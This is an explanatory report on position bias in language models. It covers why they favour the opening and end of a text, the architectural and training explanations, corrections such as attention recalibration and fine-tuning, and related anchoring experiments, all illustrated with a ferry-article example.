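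In the October study, asking GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to predict what a typical reader would highlight, rather than to pick the most important sentences, lowered their scores by about 0.04. A much smaller model trained on readers' highlights scored 0.43, well above the combination of seven. This suggests that readers' choices follow patterns a model can learn, but that instructions alone weren't enough for the two larger models to reproduce them.

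### Writing a headline from the first paragraph

For some tasks, a model does as well, or nearly as well, when it receives only the opening of a document. Kabir, Ahmed and Osama (2026), in *When Less Is Enough*, tested this by having two models write headlines for 505 Bengali religious news articles, from either the full text or only the first one to five paragraphs. They compared the results with the newspapers' own headlines.

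Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average BERTScore of 0.727 with just the first paragraph and 0.719 with the full article, a small but statistically significant difference. On METEOR, a measure of word overlap, it scored higher with the full article (0.224) than with the first paragraph (0.207). Llama 3.3's BERTScore was nearly the same with the first three paragraphs (0.755) as with the full article (0.754), and slightly lower with only the first paragraph (0.747). The opening was therefore about as good as the full article, and using three paragraphs cut the average input by more than half.

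A separate set of 2,015 articles helps explain why. In 56% of them, the first paragraph was closer in meaning to the headline than any other paragraph. In 8%, the closest paragraph was the eighth or later, so a model given only the opening would miss it.

The test also treats the newspaper's headline as the right answer. The ferry article's headline still names Pell as head, so a model that received only the first paragraph would probably write something similar and score well. A model that used paragraph nine to write "Gath replaces Pell at Norwick Ferries" would score lower, even though its headline is more accurate.

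## How transformer architecture favours the start and end of a text

The start and end of a context have more influence than the middle even in models that have had no training. This advantage comes from the transformer, the stack of attention layers and feed-forward modules that nearly all large language models use. Causal attention favours the earliest tokens, and residual connections, which carry each position's information past a layer unchanged, favour the latest. Training might add to the advantage, because writers put important facts at the start and end and models can learn that pattern.

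### More routes from the first token

Suppose a context has four tokens, and the model predicts the fifth from the list of numbers at position 4. Under causal attention, position 4 can draw on all four tokens, position 3 on the first three, position 2 on the first two, and position 1 only on the first.

With one layer, each token has a single route to position 4. In a second layer, position 4 draws on the same positions again, but positions 2 and 3 now also contain information from token 1. That information can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 4 in the second, go through position 2 or position 3, or move to position 4 in the first layer and stay there. Token 1 therefore has four routes, token 2 has three, token 3 has two and token 4 has one.

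*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the number of routes. In a model with K layers, a token d places before the final position has C(K − 1 + d, d) routes to that position, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a four-token text, tokens 1 to 4 have 10, 6, 3 and 1 routes respectively with three layers. With 24 layers, token 1 has 2,600 routes and token 4 still has one.

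Some routes carry more influence than others, so counting them doesn't show how much each token matters. But Wu and colleagues also proved that in a network with only causal attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The information at position 4, for example, can be traced backwards one layer at a time. At every layer, some of it comes from position 1, because the attention formula never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero. Position 1 draws only on itself, so all of that share originates in token 1, and the share left for the other tokens keeps shrinking. The proof assumes that the weights stay above some fixed minimum however deep the network is.

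Most models also have a positional encoding, which adjusts attention according to token position. One method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Another, RoPE, rotates the numbers used to calculate the scores, which can also favour nearby tokens. Adding layers counteracts this preference. For a penalty of m per token of distance, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is about t/(e^m − 1) places back, where t is roughly the number of layers. With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, that is about 8 places back with 10 layers and 24 with 30.

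They then trained small attention-only networks to find the right one of eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position in training, deeper networks favoured early items more, whichever positional encoding they had. Accuracy was higher at both ends than in the middle only when the training sequences favoured both ends.

According to the proof, a very deep model of this kind would predict the next word from the first token alone, but trained models with as many as 80 layers don't. The attention-only analysis omits residual connections, and two papers from 2026 add them.

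### A worked example with four tokens

In a real transformer, an attention layer adds its result to the list of numbers already at a position instead of replacing it. The last token's own information can therefore reach the top of the network without passing through attention.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies this with a simple averaging model. Before training, a network's parameters are random, so its attention scores don't reflect which tokens matter, and the attention weights are close to even. With even weights in a four-token text, position 1 gives itself a weight of 1, position 2 gives each of the first two tokens 1/2, position 3 gives each of the first three 1/3, and position 4 gives each of the four 1/4.

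Without residual connections, one layer gives each token 25% of the influence on position 4. In the second layer, position 4 averages four positions that are already averages:

- Token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 52%
- Token 2: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 27%
- Token 3: (1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 15%
- Token 4: (1/4) ÷ 4 = 6%

Suppose instead that half of each layer's output is the old list, passed through unchanged, and half is the average. After two layers, a quarter of the final list has skipped both averages, half has gone through one, and a quarter has gone through both. The part that skipped both comes entirely from token 4, so token 4's share is 25% + (1/2 × 25%) + (1/4 × 6%), or about 39%. Token 1's share is (1/2 × 25%) + (1/4 × 52%), or about 26%, and the two middle tokens have smaller shares, so the shares form a small U.

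| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, nothing passed through | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, nothing passed through | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, half passed through | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |
| Ten layers, half passed through | 87% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Ten layers, 95% passed through | 13% | 10% | 9% | 68% |

The last two rows show that residual connections don't guarantee a U-shaped pattern. With ten layers and half passed through the residual connections, the first token dominates again. This takes more layers when attention contributes less to each one.

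For L tokens and H layers, where a share α of each layer's output comes from attention, the influence of token j on the last position is:

C(L − 1, j − 1) × Σ (−1)^(m − j) × C(L − j, m − j) × (1 − α + α/m)^H

The sum runs over m from j to L. The formula is a shorter form of Chowdhury's. For token 1 of four, with two layers and α = 1/2, it gives 1 − 3(0.750)² + 3(0.667)² − (0.625)², which is the 26% in the table.

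As a text gets longer, a token's influence in a transformer with H layers and no residual connections approaches (ln 1/x)^(H − 1) ÷ (H − 1)! times an even share, where x is the token's position as a fraction of the text. A token halfway through has 69% of an even share after two layers, 24% after three and 6% after four. A token 1% of the way in has 4.6, 10.6 and 16.3 times an even share after the same numbers of layers. Residual connections increase the influence of tokens in the middle, because some information then goes through only a few averages, but they increase the final token's influence far more.

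### Measurements before and after training

Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, using gradients to measure how much each token in a 2,048-token text influenced the output at the final position. The ranking of positions by influence almost exactly matched the formula's ranking (a correlation of 0.99). Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating random numbers produces equally random numbers. Two untrained GPT-2 models, which use another kind of positional encoding, also had a U-shaped profile.

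The U remained in the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B, averaged over 200 texts, and the ratio between the most and least influential positions grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also spread the last token's advantage over the final 10–15% of the text and added sharp peaks elsewhere. To find out what caused the peaks, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with nothing between them. The trained model's peaks lined up with the joins, where the untrained model had none.

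These peaks may matter more for headline reading than the advantage of the first token. A chatbot's context usually begins with the operator's instructions, so the ferry headline isn't at the start. If the user's question follows the article, paragraph nine isn't at the end either. But the headline is still at the start of a new document, and if models give extra influence to such boundaries, an article's opening could have more influence wherever the article is in the context. This is only a possibility, because the peaks come from one small model and may help it detect a change of document more than they help it use the words there.

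Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) worked with larger, trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They proved, under mild conditions on the attention weights, that causal attention moves influence towards the start of a text as layers accumulate, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens both move it towards the end.

They measured how much attention contributes to each layer of a trained model, rather than assuming the same mixture in every layer, and calculated the expected profile from those measurements. They compared it with the influence they measured using gradients, for ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, giving 30 combinations. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the calculated and measured profiles, with text length scaled to 1.

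| Assumption about each layer | Average distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Half attention, half passed through | 0.60 |
| Mixture measured in each layer | 0.09 |

For texts of 256 tokens, influence under the measured mixtures would have to move by an average of only 9% of the text's length to match the real profile. The measured mixture also did best at 2,048 tokens, but sometimes by very little. For BLOOM-7B, its distance was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for the fixed half.

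Chowdhury calls an earlier version of this theory partly circular, because measurements from trained models can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of training. The objection is fair for the five RoPE models, whose results are calculated using attention patterns from the trained model. It applies less to the five ALiBi models. Herasimchyk and colleagues removed everything that depends on the words from that calculation and kept only the causal rule, the distance penalty, the number of layers and the measured mixtures, though the mixtures still come from training.

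They criticise the averaging model for the problem shown in the table's ten-layer row. If attention contributes a fixed amount at every layer, however small, the first token ends up with all the influence as layers are added. They prove that this happens whenever the layers' contributions sum to infinity, and that later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite. At the end of a long text, the averaging model also favours only the last token, whereas in the trained models they measured, influence rises over a broader stretch.

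The best evidence that these forces cause the bias comes from an experiment by Herasimchyk and colleagues. They weakened or strengthened attention in six trained models by multiplying every attention layer's output by 0.8 or 1.2, and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. When attention was weakened in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the last 26 positions' share of influence rose by 2.2 percentage points instead of the predicted 5.3.

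But a causal transformer doesn't have to produce a U. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that satisfies their conditions and gives the middle token 84% of the influence. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) likewise concludes that causal attention can strengthen early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage at the end, but neither alone forces a U.

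### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a related pattern in the attention weights. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes them as initial tokens that absorb excess attention even when they have little meaning. A common explanation is that each head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. The first token suits this role because every position can attend to it.

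Wu and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the structure of causal attention, in which the first token is the only one that every position can draw on, directly or through others. Earlier experiments that they cite fit this explanation. The sink is still at the first token of the whole text when each token can draw on only a limited number of preceding ones. If every token can draw on a whole block at the start, all the tokens in that block become sinks. Replacing the usual attention formula with one that allows weights of zero also reduces sinks, as their explanation would suggest. Sinks even formed in one of their own small networks, which was trained on data with no preferred position.

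But this doesn't fully explain sinks. The proofs concern influence that builds up over many layers, while a sink is a large weight within a single layer. In the averaging model, every layer's weights are even, so there is no sink, yet the first token can still dominate. The model shows why the first token would have an advantage before training, but not why trained heads put so much weight on it, so Chowdhury's statement that it reveals the "true origin" of attention sinks is too strong.

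An attention sink is also poor evidence of headline reading, because a large attention weight on a token doesn't mean its content affects the answer. In a chatbot, the sink will usually be at the start of the instructions, not on the headline.

### Influence is not accuracy

None of these theories predicts how often a model answers correctly. The gradient measurements show how strongly a token affects the output, but not whether that effect favours "Gath" over "Pell". Chowdhury says the measurements don't directly capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and accuracy to future work.

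A model can have a U-shaped influence profile and still answer about equally well wherever the fact appears in the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's influence profile peaked at both ends of a 2,048-token text. Yet when Cuconasu and colleagues moved a passage containing the answer among weak distractors, the same model's accuracy varied by less than four points.

This is possible because attention weights in a trained model depend on the words. If someone asks who runs Norwick Ferries, a head can put most of its weight on the sentence about Martin Gath, even in the middle of a long text. The averaging model omits such heads by design because an untrained network has none. Chowdhury argues that they are harder to learn for the middle of a text, because tokens there have less influence on the output and so produce weaker training signals. But the direct evidence from training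 covers only 100 steps on 50 documents, too little to show what a full training run can achieve.

### Three attempts at a correction

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure and remove the distortion that position causes in the attention of two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Tulu 2. They assumed that the attention a document receives is roughly the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position. To estimate the bonus, they put the same dummy document in each position and recorded how much attention it received.

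Suppose the first document receives 8 units of attention and the tenth receives 6, so the first seems more relevant. If the dummy receives 7 units in first place and 2 in tenth, subtracting the dummy's scores leaves 1 for the first document and 4 for the tenth. The method redistributes the model's attention according to these corrected scores.

When the right document was in the middle of 20, Vicuna's raw attention ranked it among the top three 21% of the time, while the corrected scores did so 68% of the time. The model's attention had therefore often reflected the document's relevance, but the effect of position hid this. Correcting the attention improved accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points for documents in the middle, and it helped in 22 of 24 comparisons across all positions. The correction requires additional runs of the model to measure attention at each position.

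Hsieh and colleagues also found that when the document with the answer was tenth of 20, Vicuna's wrong answers drew heavily on the first document, even after the researchers shuffled the order. This looks like headline reading applied to a list of documents, though their evidence is word overlap between the answers and the documents.

Another approach, attention sorting, reorders the documents by how much attention the model gives each one, usually several times. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* found that correcting the attention scores for position bias was not enough when the documents were sorted only once.

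A second correction changes the model's parameters. In *POSITION BIAS MITIGATES POSITION BIAS*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer with the relevant document placed first, where the model usually does best. They then moved the document and trained the model to give each word of that answer the same probability as before. An extra term in the training objective protects performance when the document comes first. The table shows accuracy with 20 documents.

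| Model | Right document 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 72.5% | 62.3% | 60.7% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, before | 73.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, after | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

Both models performed much more evenly across positions, though they lost a few points in the first position. Without the protective term, Qwen1.5-7B would have fallen to 64.5% there. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on only 20 documents, but the improvement carried over to 50, where the gap between its best and worst positions shrank from 17.8 points to 3.0. On the same questions with about 30 documents, the larger Qwen2.5-32B started with a gap of only 7.0 points, which training reduced to 3.8.

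These results are the clearest evidence that architecture doesn't determine the accuracy curve. The trained models still have causal attention, residual connections and the same number of layers. Mistral-7B reached an average of 70.2% with only 250 training examples, so much of the original drop in the middle must have come from what the model had learned, or failed to learn.

The third correction adjusts the attention sink. In *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias*, Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that tokens with more attention relative to the first token tend to matter more for the next prediction. Rescaling the attention weights between the first token and the others improved results on questions about several documents by up to 3.6%. Combined with existing fixes for positional encoding, it improved the retrieval of paired strings by up to 3.4%. These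 are the largest gains, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

None of these figures shows that a correction would help with the ferry article, whose headline is relevant to the question but names the wrong person. Without any advantage from the headline's position, the model would still have two relevant claims and would have to work out from the text that Pell's resignation came later.

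## Whether web writing habits teach models to favour the opening

Extra training can make a model use every position in a text about equally well, so its original training may partly explain why it didn't before. Much of that training text comes from the web, and people's habits could teach a model to favour openings in three ways. Writers put the important facts first, so the model may learn to rely on openings. Some readers comment on stories after seeing only the headline, and those comments become training text. Developers also train models on human ratings, and a rater who skims may prefer an answer that matches the opening of a document. Researchers have tested how the position of facts in training data affects a model, but the evidence on headline comments and skimming raters is indirect.

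### How much of the important content comes first

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make the actual next token in a text more likely. If the first paragraph of a news story helps predict later text more than the middle paragraphs do, training should strengthen the attention patterns that draw on first paragraphs. This could explain headline reading in models only if such informative openings are common in the training text and the model uses the same attention patterns when answering questions.

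In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues measured the habit of putting important information first in news by asking people to select the most important sentences in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Data that Yu and colleagues built for their retrievers suggests a similar skew in Wikipedia. They had GPT-4o-mini write questions about the beginning, middle and end of each article, and kept a question only if three rerankers all matched it clearly to the intended part. The table shows where the selected sentences and the 481,236 remaining questions came from.

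| Part of the article | Important sentences in news | Surviving questions about Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| First third | nearly 60% | 70% |
| Middle third | about 25% | 13% |
| Last third | about 15% | 17% |

The opening of a Wikipedia article usually names its subject, while later parts often say "she" or "it", so questions about the opening are probably easier to match to the right part. The Wikipedia figures don't measure how important each part is.

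The news figures depend on annotators' judgement, which varied a lot. In a related test, Kryściński and colleagues had people summarize 100 articles, averaging 16.6 sentences each, and mark the sentences they had used. At least three of five people agreed on an average of 0.6 sentences per article. When everyone had to answer the same three questions in their summary, the average rose to 1.4. People who skim also pay more attention to openings, so part of the 60% may reflect how the annotators read rather than how journalists write. Kryściński and colleagues warn that books and legal documents don't have this structure, so we can't apply the news figure to web text as a whole.

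### Training on the first three sentences

The lead-three baseline summarizes an article by copying its first three sentences. It involves no learning, so a summarization model that can't beat it may have learned little about which facts matter. In 2019, the best models on CNN/DailyMail beat it only slightly. For the ferry article, its summary would include Ruth Pell's plans but not her resignation, though lead-three does well on most news stories.

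*Make Lead Bias in Your Favor* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2019) cites earlier work in which most summarization models did much worse after researchers inserted a random sentence at the start of an article or shuffled its sentences. Shuffling can make an article harder to follow, but adding one sentence barely changes it, so these models had probably learned to rely on position. This is good evidence that a model can learn from news which part of an article to rely on. But most summarization models of that time were trained specifically to reproduce news summaries, whereas a chatbot is trained on many kinds of text.

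Zhu and colleagues then used the habit to create training data. They removed the first three sentences from each news article and trained two existing models, BART and T5, to write those sentences from the rest. The method needed no human-written summaries, but many openings were unsuitable. In a typical CNN/DailyMail article, only 47% of the words in the first three sentences recurred later, not counting common words such as "the". The researchers kept only articles where at least 65% did. This and their other filters removed about 95% of the articles they had collected, leaving 21.4 million.

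The training raised BART's score for word overlap with human summaries by 13.7% on one news collection and 6.9% on XSum, although the model had not trained on either collection's summaries.

This method removes a story's opening from the input and trains the model to write it from the body, so it can't teach the model to copy the opening. That is nearly the opposite of headline reading, but it could still go wrong with the ferry article. The model would be trained to write the three opening sentences about Pell, even though paragraph nine reports her resignation.

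### When the preference appears during training

In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) investigated when a retrieval model begins to favour openings. They used a 220-million-parameter version of T5. Each token in its encoder can draw on tokens both before and after it, so the encoder lacks the causal attention that favours early tokens in a chatbot.

The researchers first trained the model on 8 billion tokens of web documents by hiding short stretches of text, three tokens long on average, for it to fill in. Afterwards, it filled gaps about equally well in all ten parts of a document, and its embedding of a whole document resembled each part about equally.

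The researchers next used contrastive training, teaching the model to give similar embeddings to two random excerpts from the same document and less similar ones to excerpts from different documents. A document's embedding now resembled its beginning most, and the similarity tended to decrease for later parts of the document.

Finally, they trained the model on real search queries, and its preference for openings grew stronger. In that data, the relevant passage typically started only 746 characters into the document. For 1,130 queries, the researchers moved the relevant passage to ten places in the document. Search results improved when it was at the beginning and got worse when it was anywhere else, including the end. A larger retriever built on Llama 2, which uses causal attention, had the same pattern. This pattern is closer to headline reading than the U-shaped curve is, although it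 concerns finding documents rather than answering questions about them.

The excerpts came from random places, so the sampling didn't favour openings. Coelho and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the inverted pyramid from web documents, whose openings tend to represent the whole better than later parts do. That's plausible, but they didn't repeat the training on documents with a different structure. The length of the excerpts could also have contributed. None was longer than half its document, so the model had less practice with text far from the start of its input.

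The results after the initial training count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. After training on eight billion tokens of web text, the model showed no visible preference for openings until the researchers trained it to represent text with a single embedding. But the test used three-token gaps, which a model can often fill from the neighbouring words, so it could miss a preference that affects answers to questions. Chatbots also train on far more text, and by predicting the next token rather than filling gaps.

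Yu and colleagues also found only mild preferences in their eight models before training them for retrieval. The models that draw on text in both directions leaned slightly towards openings, while those with causal attention leaned towards endings. The lean towards endings may partly reflect the method of measurement, because the researchers took each causal model's embedding from its last token. Still, it gives no sign that pretraining on human text had taught the causal models to favour openings.

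Retrieval training then redirected these preferences in all eight models. When the researchers rearranged the parts of documents, the new preference stayed with the position rather than the content. But these experiments don't show that ordinary web text has the same effect during pretraining.

### Position bias without human text

If writing habits were the only reason models favour openings, a model trained on data without those habits shouldn't favour them. Three studies from 2025 tested this with artificial sequences.

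Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks to find the right one of eight labelled items. They used random vectors as the items so they could choose where the answer appeared. The training sequences had the answer always first, always in the middle, always last, or equally often first and last. Some networks had a positional encoding, while others had only causal attention to indicate order.

| Position of the answer in training | Position favoured with a positional encoding | Position favoured with causal attention only |
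|---|---|---|
| First | First | First |
| Middle | Middle | First |
| Last | Last | First |
| First or last | Both ends | First |

The networks with a positional encoding learned whatever positional preference the data contained, while those without one could learn only the preference that causal attention already favours. Most chatbots have some form of positional encoding, so their training data could teach them to favour any position.

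The inverted pyramid alone can't explain a U-shaped curve, which appeared only when the answers were at both ends. A model that learned only from inverted-pyramid text should do best at the start and steadily worse after that. To explain a U, web text would also have to reward attention to the end, and it may, since the next word often depends on the last few. Wu and colleagues mention that human memory, which also favours both ends of a list, may have led people to put critical information at both ends of a text, but they say the structure of positional bias in natural language "remains unclear".

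Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, borrowed two tasks from research on human memory. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven words.

When trained on the whole-list task, the models recalled words almost perfectly from every position. The primacy effect appeared in the order of their answers, which usually began with words from the start of the list. The task didn't reward this order, because every word counted equally and the researchers had shuffled the target answers. The result shows that a preference for the start can arise without any skew in the data, but it doesn't show that this preference makes a model miss later facts.

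Training on the last few words produced a recency effect. When trained on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled words from the beginning and end of the list better than words from the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it began its answers with words from either end. This suggests that a larger model can have the same preference without losing accuracy.

The researchers also gave the whole-list task to two other networks. A recurrent network, which processes a list one word at a time, did best on the first words and began its answers with them. T5, which has a bidirectional encoder, was equally likely to begin its answers anywhere in the list. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the primacy effect requires both a task that covers the whole list and a network that processes it in order. The comparison supports this, but the networks also differ in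 other ways.

To test the role of attention sinks, the researchers disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks. This removed the primacy effect, and in the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks it also removed the U shape. On the whole-list task, however, recall got worse throughout the list, especially for the first word. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses. The sinks therefore seem to help the model recall the whole list, so removing them to correct a preference for the start would also weaken recall of the rest.

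*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) reports a primacy effect in a network without attention. A state-space model processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Morita trained one on lists of 64 to 256 random integers, then tested whether it could tell which integers had been in the list. The model was most accurate for integers from the start of the list, although the theory behind its design predicts that older items fade. The LSTM, an older kind of network with a running memory, was equally accurate across the whole list.

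This provides little direct evidence about chatbots. A standard transformer got every answer right, so the task couldn't show whether it favoured any position. Morita still argues that primacy effects in language models must come from their data or task, because a transformer gets information about order only from its positional encoding. But Morita overlooks causal attention, which by itself gave the networks in the table above a preference for the first position.

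Morita also points out that human text could produce a preference that only looks like position bias. In an earlier experiment, a language model tended to choose the first labels in a list, but the labels were always numbered in order from "Label 1". Low numbers are more common than high ones in ordinary text, so the model may have preferred the number 1 rather than the first position.

### What web text could add to the architecture

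These experiments show that a model can favour the start of a sequence without training on human text, but architecture doesn't explain everything. T5 showed no such preference when it recalled random nouns, yet a version of it came to strongly favour openings after contrastive training on web documents. Causal attention is therefore not necessary for this preference, at least in retrieval.

A chatbot's architecture most likely makes it favour some positions in a text before any training, and training then strengthens, weakens or redirects that preference. Web text can't have created the U-shaped pattern of influence that Chowdhury found in untrained models. It might explain the peaks at document boundaries, which appeared only after training, though the model may just have learned to detect a change of topic.

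Differences between models are harder to interpret. Rahimi and colleagues cite studies in which some models favour the start and others strongly favour the end. If web writing habits dominated, models trained on similar web text should favour the same part. But models differ in both training data and design, and developers often don't publish either in detail, so comparing finished models can't separate the effects of data from those of design.

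### Training on reordered documents

The best test would be to train two models with the same design, starting parameters and web pages, changing only the order of the paragraphs. One would train on the pages as written, and the other on pages with their paragraphs in random order, so that important facts were equally likely to appear anywhere. A third model could train on pages with their paragraphs in reverse order.

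Researchers could then give all three models new articles with a correction at different depths, as in the test described earlier. If the model trained on shuffled pages favoured openings as much as the first model did, architecture would be the more likely cause. If it favoured them less, the difference would show how much the order of web text contributes. If the third model favoured endings, that would show that web text can reverse the preference as well as strengthen it.

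Shuffling would also make the pages less coherent, and a model trained on many of them might learn to use distant text less. Its accuracy would then fall at every position, so researchers would need to compare how accuracy varies with position rather than overall accuracy. They could also repeat the test using only pages whose paragraphs make sense in any order, such as lists of frequently asked questions.

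No published study seems to have trained such a set of models to measure position bias, but two have done something similar for other purposes. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) examines matched models trained on books and Wikipedia, some on the original text and some on text with scrambled word order. Most of the scrambling was within sentences, so each document's opening stayed at the top. *SLM* (2020) describes a model trained to restore the original order of sentences, which its developers shuffled in half of the training batches. Training on reordered text is therefore feasible, and at the scale of the 2022 study it reportedly takes 72 hours on 64 graphics processors. A result at that scale might not hold for a much larger chatbot.

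### Comments from people who saw only the headline

Suppose a reader sees the headline about Norwick Ferries and writes "Congratulations to Ruth Pell!" in the comments. If a model trains on the whole page, the headline helps it predict that comment, but paragraph nine doesn't. From many pages like this, the model could learn to make little use of an article's body when it writes a reaction to the story.

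If the reader posts the comment on a social media site instead, the training text may contain only the headline and the comment. Without the article's body, the model can't learn to ignore it, but it could learn to respond to a headline without asking for more, much as a search agent does when it answers from a snippet. The effect of headline comments therefore depends on whether the training text keeps articles and comments together.

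Comments are almost certainly available as training text. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. One of its categories covers both comment sections and discussion forums, because language models had trouble telling them apart. But a page's format doesn't show whether the commenters had read the article. The Facebook data on unclicked shares doesn't show this either, because it contains no comments.

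The closest experiment is in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), which continued training models on either junk posts from Twitter/X or a control set. The junk posts were associated with declines in reasoning and long-context understanding, which persisted after several attempts to repair them. This shows that social media posts can affect how well a model uses a long text, but not that the model came to favour openings, because a model that got worse at every position would also score lower. The experiment also didn't separate posts reacting to headlines from other posts.

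A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same articles with different comments. One copy would get comments that respond only to the headline, and the other would get comments of similar length and tone that respond to facts further down. If the first copy missed more corrections that appear late in an article, that would support the hypothesis. Until someone runs a test like this, the hypothesis is a reasonable conjecture about how a model might learn to react to headlines, but a weak explanation for errors a model makes when it has the full article.

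### Raters who skim

After pretraining, developers often show human raters two answers to the same request and train the model to produce answers like the one the raters prefer. Suppose a rater compares two summaries of the ferry article, one that names Pell as head of the company and one that names Martin Gath. If the rater reads only the headline and first paragraph, they will probably think the second summary is wrong. If this happens often enough, the training will reward summaries that agree with the openings of articles.

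Raters who work quickly may concentrate on the earlier parts of a text, as students did when Duggan and Payne gave them too little time to read the whole. Kryściński and colleagues found low agreement about which sentences matter, which suggests that a rater may also not notice when a summary omits something important. But neither study involved rating a model's answers, so they show only that the conditions for the problem may exist.

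Ratings also can't be the original source of the preference for the start. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which Rahimi and colleagues studied, gave the first words extra importance in its early layers without training on human preferences. The networks trained on random nouns and integers had no raters either. Raters could still strengthen an existing preference if they skim, or weaken it if they read carefully.

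Researchers could test the raters before they test a model. They would show raters articles with a correction near the top or near the end, and ask them to choose between an accurate summary and an outdated one. If raters chose the outdated summary more often when the correction was near the end, especially when they had little time, their ratings could teach a model to favour openings. Researchers could then train one copy of a model on the hurried ratings and another on the careful ones to see whether the hurried ratings have that effect.

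## How partial evidence becomes a confident wrong reading

The wording of an answer doesn't show how much of the ferry article the model used, or how close it came to a different answer. Suppose the headline makes "Pell" the most likely name, and paragraph nine then raises the probability of "Gath" from 5% to 40%, leaving "Pell" ahead. If the model writes the most likely name, the reader sees only "Pell", probably followed by a description of Pell's plans.

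Experiments outside search have tested parts of this process. Some give a model an early number or verdict and measure how much its answer changes. Others reveal a task piece by piece, change the details of a familiar question, or leave out the material the question is about.

### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring occurs when a value seen earlier pulls a later judgement toward it. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

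In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave similar prompts to six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. In a typical prompt, a spinner had stopped at 10 or 65, and the model was asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN was higher or lower than that number, then asked to guess the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and used these probabilities to compute an average answer, rather than collecting written ones. Across five questions, the high number usually raised this average, and the median difference for the six models was 7.17 percentage points. That is well below the 20-point difference in people, but the human figure comes from a single, different question.

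The study also removed parts of the prompt in every combination to estimate how much the number itself contributed. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high number often raised the model's estimate but had a smaller measured contribution than the low number. This can happen because the contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers. It mostly shows whether the number makes percentages in general more likely, so a shift from low percentages to high ones could leave it unchanged.

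*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) added a better control. The study turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed one of the anchors. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

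Both anchors moved all four models' answers in the expected direction. The high anchor moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers by 20% of the range between the anchors, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 2%. In one question, the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49, so a 20% shift would be about seven days and a 2% shift less than one day.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that carry this effect. They ran the control prompt, kept the internal values on a chosen set of pathways, and replaced the rest with values from the anchored prompt. If the chosen pathways carry the effect, the right answer should lead the anchor by as much as it does in the control. Sets of pathways between components scored 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1 on this test, while sets of whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Low and high anchors acted through nearly the same layers of a given model,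 but the most important pathways differed between the base and instruction-tuned versions, so a correction that works on one version may fail on the other.

Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models with low confidence are susceptible to anchors even when they answer accurately, while confidently wrong models can resist them, so accuracy alone is not enough to protect a model from anchoring.

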